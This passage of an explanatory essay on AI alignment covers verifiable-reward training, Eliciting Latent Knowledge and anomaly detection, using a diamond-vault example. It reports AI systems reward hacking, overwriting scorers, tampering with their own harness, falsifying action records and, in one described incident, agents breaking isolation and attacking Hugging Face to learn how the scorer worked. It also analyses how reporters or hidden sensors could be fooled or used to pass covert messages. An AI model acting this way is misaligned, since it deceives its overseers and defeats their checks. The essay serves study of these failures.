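Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. If the verifier accepts two attempts out of eight, each of the two gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7. If it accepts only one, that attempt gets about 2.6. So if the verifier wrongly accepts one answer to a problem the model can't solve, that answer has more influence than a right answer to an easier problem.

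The main advantage of RLVR is that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. An owner can reward a proof that she couldn't have found and might not understand. Anyone who doubts the proof checker's result can check the same proof on another computer.

Verifiers still make mistakes. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, a right answer earns on average

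$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

more than a wrong one. Theory predicts that learning slows as $J$ shrinks, stops at zero and goes in the wrong direction below it. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, one checker that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50.

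Random errors in the reward often do little damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on the mathematics problems, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct the training for known error rates.

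An error that the model can learn to trigger is far more harmful. In a controlled arithmetic experiment from the same survey, researchers made the verifier accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve answers with a thoughtful-sounding opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent learned to fill its answers with strings that looked like complicated code, which caused the language model judging them to accept wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this particular trick.

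A flawed verifier doesn't always lead a model to exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small model on 250 simple programming tasks, one with the tasks' original tests, about three for each, and the other with a replacement set of about a hundred. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 rounds, and the model had already written the same kinds of wrong programs before training, so it apparently never learned to aim for the mistakes that the tests rewarded. Zhang replicated the main measurements in two other small models but makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

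### When the check misses what the designer meant

Lean, a widely used program for checking proofs, guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to translate the intended claim into that statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how this can go wrong, using the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translation that omits the requirement that the set be non-empty is false, because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. This mistake does limited harm, because the false statement has no valid proof.

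A mistranslation that is easy to prove causes more trouble. The theorem says that some point $x$ has a value at least as high as every point $y$:

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ f(y) \le f(x).$$

If the translator swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes

$$\forall y\, \exists x:\ f(y) \le f(x),$$

which is trivially true, because $x$ can be $y$ itself. An AI rewarded for proofs would earn its point with one line, and Lean would be right to accept it. *The Faithfulness Gap* argues that provable mistranslations are the ones most likely to occur in practice, and that later proofs may then rely on them.

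Automatic translation can remove errors that it should preserve. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to find their mistakes. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One common cause was that a wrong step, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, wouldn't compile, so the system revised the translation until it did, which removed the student's mistake. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check that the proof is sound and asks human experts whether each formal statement means what the original sentence meant. This still relies on human judgment, but people only have to judge the statement and Lean can check the proof, even if it is very long.

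Program tests can reject code that does what the designer meant, as well as accept code that doesn't. Developers long compared their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. One problem's tests required a function name that its description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used another name failed.

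The audit covered only hard cases, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from training. One model solved 31 problems that the auditors considered nearly impossible, which suggested that it had seen the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of the tests were again too strict, but some were so weak that they let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers found this weakness in 9.4% of the tasks, and an AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound,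 at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones.

Weak tests matter most when they reward a different kind of answer from the one the designer wanted. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east." The verifier checked only whether the answer classified the given trains correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, and others wrote a list of particular cars in the form of a rule.

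Helff and colleagues caught this by renaming all the trains and cars and testing the same answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. Models trained with RLVR, such as the GPT-5 family, took the shortcut, and models trained without it never did. GPT-5-mini took it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. The models differ in many ways, so these comparisons alone can't isolate the cause, and Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with different verifiers. The copy rewarded by the original check increasingly used the shortcut, while the copy rewarded by the renaming check didn't. All the tasks came from this one kind of puzzle.

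The verifier in this experiment ran its test correctly, and nobody tampered with anything, but the test was easier than the task. Similarly, a heat probe can correctly show that a stone conducts heat well when the owner wanted to know whether the stone was hers.

### When the agent can reach the checker

A verifier is a program on some computer, and its verdict is a file or a signal that something else could alter. When the reward is for a mathematical proof, the designer can simply check the proof again on a machine the AI has never had access to. This is harder when the AI has to work on the same computer as the tests, as programming agents often do.

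Gupta and Joshi cite training experiments in which models could overwrite the program that scored them. By the end, one small model overwrote it in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another study, only two of eight models learned to cheat without first seeing examples. The models learned to cheat most readily when they could earn little reward honestly.

Larger models now cheat on tests often enough to interfere with measuring their abilities. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In some cases, the model obtained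 information about hidden tests or expected answers.

METR estimates a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, as it usually does. If it excludes those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, and adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

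An agent that improves itself may have even more access, because it can rewrite its own harness, the software that runs the model, scores its results and keeps the records. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which two edited lines in a larger and otherwise harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score. Wang and colleagues used a language model to examine published records from five systems. It flagged tampering in all five, in 18.3% to 84.6% of rounds. In the two systems with the longest runs, the best final agents still contained an average of 3.5 and 5.2 flagged changes, some from the first ten rounds.

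These percentages are uncertain because people checked only a sample of the model's findings. In a test with planted edits, the auditing model found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. The category is also broad, covering faulty records and missing components, whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

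The most serious incident so far began with an OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

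Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They were in a similar position to an AI in the vault that could never guard successfully, which would gain from tampering after two nights instead of 40. The agents had already obtained the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they got those answers, so they looked for ways to deceive or alter the scorer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

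METR's investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. This was so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI tools to read it, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore an interpretation, though the agents' written reasoning supports it. The incident fits the argument by Cohen and colleagues that an advanced agent has reason to investigate where its reward comes from. But it took place during a test, so we can't tell from it which earlier training produced the behavior.

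In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, strengthening the scoring programs reduced successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the models' success at the tasks.

### The diamond is not a theorem

No proof can establish that the diamond is in the vault tonight, because a proof only derives conclusions from premises. The owner could prove that if the stone's density is 3.52 grams per cubic centimeter, no other stone she considers possible has that density, the instrument works, and nobody has moved the stone since the measurement, then the diamond is there. Lean could check this inference, but each premise is a claim about the latent state. An AI could get the conclusion accepted by faking the density reading, without attacking the proof.

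Formal methods can still shorten the list of things that might go wrong. The owner might have a proof that the lock software never opens the door without her code. Thieves could still cut through the wall, but she would no longer need to worry about that bug.

Whether an agent did its task in the intended way is also a physical fact, but evaluators can't establish it from the submitted answer alone. They need a record of what happened, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify their records. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated, and all the falsifications were small in scale. If an agent can write to the record of its actions, evaluators should be as suspicious of that record as they would be of a camera image.

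### Paying for an inspection

The owner can add a measurement that the AI doesn't control. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that an inspector visits unannounced during the usual 100 nights and tests the stone. If the diamond is missing, the AI loses $L$ points. Without inspections, guarding earns 95 points and covering the lens earns 98.

An AI that guards will sometimes lose the diamond to thieves anyway, so an inspector finds it missing 5% of the time. If the AI covers the lens and leaves the doors open, an inspector always finds it missing. Guarding is then worth $95 - 0.05qL$ and covering the lens is worth $98 - qL$, so guarding is better when

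$$qL > \frac{3}{0.95} \approx 3.16.$$

A 10% chance of inspection requires a penalty of about 32 points, and a 1% chance requires about 316. The AI has more to gain over longer periods, so the owner needs more inspections or larger penalties. The expected penalty has to be about 5.1 points per 100 nights if the AI plans for 1,000 nights, but about 5.3 is enough however far ahead it plans.

Inspectors also make mistakes, so the condition becomes $qL > 3.16/J$, with the same $J$ used for verifiers. An inspector who overlooks a missing diamond 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time has a $J$ of 0.7, which raises the threshold to about 4.5. If thieves always leave a glass copy and the inspector accepts every copy, no penalty is large enough to make inspection work.

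This penalty does not deter one form of tampering. An AI that covers the lens but keeps guarding earns $98 - 0.05qL$, always three points more than honest guarding. The owner still has her diamond on 95 nights, but she can no longer see when it disappears. She can fix this by having the inspector check the lens as well and applying the same penalty if it is covered. The threshold for that case is again 3.16.

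The calculation also holds only if the AI can't predict the visit, keep the inspector out or influence the report. An AI that knew the date could take the photograph down for one night. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents expected someone to check how they had got their answers, and many responded by trying to make the evidence look right. An AI that expects inspections may likewise put its effort into passing them, so the owner's estimate of $q$ should allow for visits in which it fools the inspector.

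### Sensors that the AI doesn't know about

Hidden sensors would cost the owner less than inspectors. She might put a scale under the pedestal and leave its readings out of the score. An AI that covers the lens to raise its score gains nothing by also faking the weight, so if it lets thieves take the diamond, the scale will probably reveal the theft. But if the AI replaces the diamond with a copy that weighs the same, the scale may not detect the swap, even if the AI doesn't know the scale exists.

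A hidden sensor also becomes less useful each time the owner acts on it. If she retrains the AI whenever the scale shows that the diamond is missing, and stops once it no longer does, she may have selected an AI that makes both the camera and the scale show a diamond whether or not it is there. The scale is most useful if she treats a missing diamond as a reason to reconsider the whole design.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what an AI knows. Researchers have proposed more ambitious ways to use extra sensors to help people do this. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each might fail.

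One proposal keeps some sensors out of the AI's training but shows their readings to the people who label its training examples. They might then notice tampering they would otherwise miss. The center worries that the AI could learn to predict the hidden readings too, and then answer the way a person who had seen everything would. It might notice the sensors, or infer their likely positions from what the owner has done before. When in doubt, it could assume that a sensor exists and work out what that sensor would show.

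Another proposal trains a model to predict the reading of any sensor from a description of it. The owner could then ask about thousands of sensors without building them. But all the training examples come from sensors that were actually installed. If the model's information rules out a scale under the pedestal, it may treat a request for that scale's reading only as evidence that someone typed a strange description, and its prediction could be almost anything. A more basic problem is that an AI that finds and alters every sensor in the vault would have altered this one too, so the false reading may be the correct prediction.

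In the center's most extreme case, tiny machines take apart the contents of the room and replace them with imitations. The imitations respond to every test as the real objects would, so no sensor the owner could install would reveal the change.

The owner might instead ask a second AI to design an experiment after the event, such as building an X-ray machine to show her that the vault is really empty. This fails if the first AI controls the instruments that record the result or the equipment that carries out the experiment. Even if the first AI needs working sensors for its own purposes, it could still tamper with the owner's, because it could build others for itself or hide the information it needs in an image that looks innocent to people.

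Evidence of tampering from an experiment may also mean little, because a sufficiently capable AI could make an untouched vault look suspicious. The owner could look for cases where a short series of actions exposes the problem, assuming that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking it from scratch. The center gives a counterexample in which undoing $10N + 100$ steps of tampering takes $N$ steps. Undoing 200 steps of tampering takes only 10 steps, but undoing 2,100 takes 200, as many as the simpler tampering took in the first place. The vault with the most thorough tampering would then look no more suspicious by this test than an untouched one.

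Another proposal is for the owner to stop any plan that begins like a clumsy attempt at tampering that people would recognize, because covert tampering might begin with the same steps. The center replies that some covert plans may work only if every step is exactly right. Changing a step would then produce no tampering, so there would be no visible attempt to compare the covert plan with.

The Alignment Research Center says these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Someone who wants a guarantee that holds for any AI, however capable, has to address each one. But the owner of a particular AI can ask how much evidence it would have to forge. The diamond's theft might leave traces in the weight on the pedestal, the guard's log, the alarm company's records and the stock of a dealer in another city, and the AI may be able to reach only some of these.

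Forging many independent records is hard even for a very skilled forger. As before, if discovery ends all further points, covering the lens over 100 nights is worthwhile only if the AI has at least a 97% chance of escaping notice. An AI with a 99% chance of forging any single record has a 96% chance of forging all four if there are four, so the plan is no longer worthwhile. Six records would be enough to deter the AI however far ahead it planned.

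Separate records add little protection if they share a weakness, as sensors do when all their readings pass through one computer. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models acting as judges provided only about as much independent evidence as two. In the vault, several cameras are little better than one at detecting a good copy of the stone. Forgery may also become easier when agents divide the work. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident together reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

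## Training a system to report what it knows

Suppose the vault's AI plans by prediction. It considers many sequences of actions, and a component called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show for each one. If a plan puts a photograph of the diamond over the lens and lets thieves take the diamond, a good predictor will still forecast an image of a diamond. It has to account for the photograph to get this right, since the camera would otherwise show an empty pedestal. The information the owner wants is therefore already somewhere inside the predictor, and she could try asking for it.

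Christiano and colleagues developed this proposal in 2021. If the answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" were "no", the owner could reject the plan, however good its predicted image looked. She wouldn't need to understand how the trick worked. The difficulty is training a system to report what the predictor has inferred.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

In their design, a neural network first infers what is happening and then predicts the video. A reporter uses the results of the first stage to answer questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on easy cases, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault so that any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep answering truthfully when they can no longer tell what happened.

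To examine this hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Given the values of some nodes, one can infer probabilities for the rest. In the vault example, both nets include the AI's actions and the camera images. The person's net might also have a node for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's net might instead have a node for each point in space, with values for what could be there.

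A direct translator finds the points where the predictor has placed the diamond and checks which of the person's three locations they belong to. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted image, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Let $z$ be the predictor's inferred state, $\hat o(z)$ the image it predicts and $a$ the actions. If $T$ translates the predictor's concepts into human ones and $H$ stands for human inference, the two reporters compute

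$$\text{translator: } T(z), \qquad \text{simulator: } H(\hat o(z), a).$$

When the lens is clear, the translator and the simulator both answer "yes" if the diamond is there and "no" if the pedestal is empty. When a photograph covers the lens and the arm's movements are too complicated for a person to follow, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes", but people can't supply reliable labels for such cases.

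| 1,000 training cases | Translator marked wrong | Simulator marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 0 | 0 |
| 10 labels wrong because a glass copy fooled the labeler | 10 | 0 |

If all the labels are correct, the reporter that training produces depends on which one the method favors. If 10 are wrong, training to reduce errors favors the simulator, because the simulator repeats the labeler's mistakes. An owner who compared the two reporters on these labels would also conclude that the translator was worse.

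Christiano and colleagues expect label errors to be the easier part of the problem. Trainers could penalize an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative. They could train another AI to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people withhold judgment in doubtful cases. They could also look for the few examples that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing situations, then recheck or discard them. If the labelers withheld judgment on the 10 nights with a glass copy, the two reporters would be scored only on the other 990, where neither makes an error, so they would be tied again and training would favor neither.

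### "Knows" and "narrow"

We can say that a reporter has failed only if we can say what the model knew. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define this knowledge, but they list conditions that together would make a convincing case. The question must concern something definite in the world, and the right and wrong answers must be very different. The model must understand how people use the words. Its computation must contain a feature that reliably tracks the fact, and its prediction must have been accurate because of that feature.

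In the vault, this might be a feature that changes when a photograph covers the lens and that improves the forecasts. If the model can also predict how people talk about covered lenses, and the reporter still answers that the lens is clear, the reporter has given an answer that the model knew was wrong.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the problem to "narrow" questions, which already mean something to the person asking and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood the situation. For example, an AI that describes the world in terms of physical fields may have no single object corresponding to a chair. Asked whether this is the chair someone sat in a minute ago, it should still say "yes" if nothing has happened to the chair. It should also correctly report why the chair looks the same. If someone has replaced the chair with a lookalike, the AI should not say that nothing happened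 to it. Likewise, the vault's owner could learn that thieves had swapped her stone even if she hadn't settled which stones count as diamonds.

The restriction also leaves some strange events unreported. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence which number he names when someone asks for a random one. "It was random" would be an acceptable explanation, because people have no better account of such choices. But if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, it would be wrong to explain his answer by saying he learned it at school.

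Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for safety, because people who know they are alive, well and in control can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. They acknowledge that this approach is weak against subtle manipulation. A ten-second advertisement might lead someone to devote herself to making paperclips five years later, and no narrow question would reveal anything wrong. They tentatively suggest comparing many possible futures that look equally good to her now. If she ends up wanting paperclips in only one of them, the AI should give that wish little weight.

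### Penalties that might favor the translator

Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker responds with a counterexample, which describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that the method might produce with it. The builder can then argue that the counterexample is inconsistent or propose a new method. Christiano and colleagues accept any plausible counterexample because they want a method that works for any AI, however capable. They worry that methods suited to human-level systems could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning. But this standard can rule out methods that would have worked on every AI anyone built.

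The two reporters can give identical answers in training, so the builder might choose between them by how they compute those answers. A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity might therefore favor the translator.

The breaker replies by proposing a very detailed predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In their example, people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects that drift or flicker and follow a few rules. The translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object. If the patterns are large enough, storing them takes more space than describing how the people reason, so the penalty favors the simulator.

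A penalty on computing time can fail in the same way, but it has a better chance of working because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. The builder would need a set of training cases that are slow to work out from the images but quick for the translator to answer. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether such a set exists.

The builder can also use the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the image last, so penalizing a reporter for relying on late results should hurt the simulator. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can tell that either the diamond will be there or people will believe it is. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but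 not whether he will steal it. The bad reporter can therefore answer before the translator can.

Another penalty applies to reporters that work with too many predictors. A translator is made for one predictor and produces nonsense if the internal variables change their meanings. A simulator works with any predictor whose images it can read. But it could avoid the penalty by checking for the predictor it was trained with and giving senseless answers for every other one. This check adds little complexity if the predictor is easy to describe. A simulation of physics might be, since a few laws can govern an enormous number of atoms.

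Patterns across many cases may also reveal a simulator. Suppose a sequence of memory operations helps to corrupt the camera. On nights with this sequence, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defense of the diamond, so the diamond appears on camera on about half the nights. People don't understand the sequence and consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely. A simulator therefore reports each on about 25% of nights, but hardly ever both on the same night, because either one is enough to explain the image. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide on about 6% of nights. The translator's answers don't show this pattern, so the owner could penalize this pattern in training.

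A bad reporter could adjust its answers to remove the patterns that people check for. To know which way to adjust them, it might have to run the large predictor many times, in which case honest translation would take less computation. The breaker replies that a model of intermediate size might be enough. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from watertight, and they consider consistency checks one of the more promising directions.

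### Better labels and the mismatch of concepts

The builder can instead look for training cases on which the two reporters disagree and someone still knows the right answer. For example, a person could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then label what she did. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. She exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, and the translator gives the right one.

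The breaker then describes a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches every label the operator can provide, but it still fails if the AI later corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no person knows about, because the human net doesn't include that property.

The builder next tries to expand human knowledge with AI assistants that help people propose hypotheses, run experiments and understand the results. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification aim to make the assistants trustworthy by breaking hard tasks into parts until people can check the smallest ones. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works. Even so, gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training, may acquire some knowledge with much less computing than science does.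 In their example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computing to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

This matters because the goal is a solution that uses only slightly more computing than training the AI without it. If the owner has to stop her research when this budget runs out, a reporter that simulates the best-informed person she could have produced will still match all her labels, but it will miss any tampering that can be recognized only with knowledge she didn't have time to gain.

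People might avoid this limit by adopting the best available Bayes net themselves, an approach called imitative generalization. A search finds the changes to the human net that help people make the best predictions, and people then use the improved net to label the training cases. The breaker's counterexample is that the best net may have no node for "diamond" or "thief". People could use it to predict the image, but they couldn't tell from it whether the diamond was there.

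Ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts the AI and the person use to describe the world. The AI might represent atoms where people think of solid objects. It might predict social trends without representing any individual's wishes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which the model's internal categories have no short description in human terms.

People might still recognize the right translation once they had the net. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe, together with a program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the code to familiar objects would perhaps take only a few years. Training a reporter, however, requires a test that identifies the correct match for any net, and a search for whatever satisfies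 human judges may return the human simulator again. This makes the freedom of interpretation that Putnam described a practical problem. Christiano and colleagues expect de Blanc's method of translating goals between models to have a similar weakness.

None of these counterexamples shows that ordinary training will produce a human simulator. If a network represents diamonds much as people do, the translator may be simple, and training may find it without special measures. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

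### What 197 proposals added

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit behind this work, offered prizes for new training methods. According to *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The winning proposals dealt with the counterexamples published by then, but the center presented further counterexamples to most of the winning ideas.

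Two nights can produce the same image even though the diamond is present on one and missing on the other. The simulator gives the same answer on both nights, so a trainer might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the image. Its answers would then vary, but not according to whether the diamond was there.

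Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help less. But the reporter could still pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A trainer can remove irrelevant questions like that one, but whenever tampering is possible, the image leaves some facts undetermined, and the reporter can use its answers about them as a code.

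Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to require that the reporter's answers change gradually. In a series of thefts, a screen showing a picture of the diamond might go up in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames, too fast for anyone watching to see. Asked whether the diamond is there, the simulator switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" at the tenth attempt, although the theft has hardly changed, while the translator says "no" throughout. The requirement favors the translator only if similar events have similar representations in the predictor. A predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences could reverse "the diamond is there" by adding "not", and then the translator's answers would also jump after a tiny internal change.

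The center was surprised by how many entrants had arrived at similar ideas, most of which it had already considered.

### Asking why the diamond appears

The Alignment Research Center's next approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is meant to detect tampering without translating the predictor's concepts. It starts from a set of nights on which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Researchers look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to forecast this image. When a new plan also leads to an image of the diamond, they check whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, the owner can reject the plan without knowing what would have happened.

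In a predictor that simulates physics, the normal explanation for the image might be that light reaches the camera from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames. The image stays the same, but the explanation is now that the thief built something that reflects light the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would count as an anomaly. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. The method could therefore detect a swap that no test of the stone would reveal, if the predictor represented the swap.

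The same strictness could cause false alarms. If the owner has the stone cleaned and put back, the normal reason it stays on the pedestal no longer applies, although nothing is wrong. How often this happens would depend on how broadly the researchers define the normal reason.

The approach looks for cases where the predictor reaches its forecast in an unusual way. Ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, could miss such a case if the plan itself looks normal. The center suggests testing methods on networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them behave differently. When an input contains the trigger, a successful method should detect that the network's output has a different cause from usual.

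To apply this to the vault, researchers would have to define what counts as an explanation, work out how to test whether it covers a new case, and find explanations for large networks. The center warned that the last step might be impossible.

By 2026 this plan had become optional. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a precise mathematical conjecture. The center now concentrates on estimating a network's behavior from its internal structure, without assuming that unobserved behavior resembles what has been observed.

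In an example from number theory, each whole number up to $2^{30}$ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 60 of 100 sampled numbers score +1, sampling suggests an average of 0.2. The alternative starts from reasons to expect an even split and treats the scores as independent. The 100 known scores then give almost no information about the rest, which are expected to cancel out. The known scores add up to 20, so the estimate is $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. If the scores are not independent, the researchers expect to find some structure that explains why, and they would add it to the estimate.

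The Alignment Research Center's working conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some estimate of this kind is on average at least as good as sampling. The center has a method that beats sampling on simple networks with random parameters, and it has launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure. According to the researcher's account, the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use that structure.

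If the method worked, it could reveal rare failures that tests miss. Suppose the vault's AI would tamper in one situation in a million. An owner who tried 100,000 random situations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no tampering. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the risk by following how structure forms during training, and then to train the AI until the estimate is acceptably low. This still requires a definition of good behavior. A researcher there considers this the most neglected part of the agenda, and says that the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good remains a technical problem.

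### When a perfect translator misses the diamond

A direct translator can report only what the predictor represents. The essay *Is ELK enough?* describes predictors for which this isn't enough. Suppose a plan feeds all the sensors the readings they would have had if the AI had done nothing, and nobody ever removes the deception. The real diamond then no longer affects any reading, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and use the same internal variable for the fake diamond in the readings. A perfect translator would find only one diamond in the model, and it would report that the diamond was still there even if thieves had taken the real one.

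The owner could ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must have represented the tampering at some point, because otherwise it couldn't have known it was safe to stop tracking the real diamond. But the essay then considers a plan in which the AI builds a second AI smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what the second AI will do, only that the camera will keep showing a diamond, much as a chess player can expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen without knowing his next move. Such a predictor might never represent any tampering. The owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper, and there may be further questions she hasn't thought of.

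In the comments, a reader replies that a system can't exploit facts it doesn't know. By the standard Christiano and colleagues use, the reporter hasn't failed either, because the predictor no longer knows where the diamond is. The essay's defense is that one component may choose the plan while another predicts the plan's results, so the planner could know about a trick that the predictor misses. The reader agrees that this arrangement is dangerous and prefers a design in which planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation. The author accepts that the essay's examples wouldn't really apply to that design.

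The owner could also train the predictor in a way that rewards keeping track of the diamond. If she sometimes opens the vault and records what she finds, and the predictor has to forecast those records too, its score again depends on whether the diamond is really there. This helps only if the AI can't falsify the records as well.

### When the report earns the reward

Once the AI's reward depends on the report, a "yes" is another signal the AI can produce for reward. Suppose the reporter recognizes 99% of randomly chosen tampering plans. If the AI considers 1,000 such plans, about 10 will get past the reporter. Each is worth 98 points over 100 nights and guarding is worth 95, so a search for the highest score will choose one of the 10. The reporter's success rate on random plans is therefore a poor guide to whether it will recognize the plan the search selects.

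A perfect translator would remove these errors but still pass on the predictor's mistakes, and the search would exploit those too. Training may also change the internal states that the reporter reads. If the reward adjusts the layers that the planner and reporter share, it can strengthen states that lead to a "yes" whether or not the diamond is there. The owner could keep the reporter out of training and use it only to reject plans, but it would become less useful each time she retrained the AI in response, as would the hidden scale under the pedestal.

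For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely learned something close to human simulation, so a report of a problem people would have missed deserves attention even if all the other reporters disagree. This reasoning does not hold if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another.

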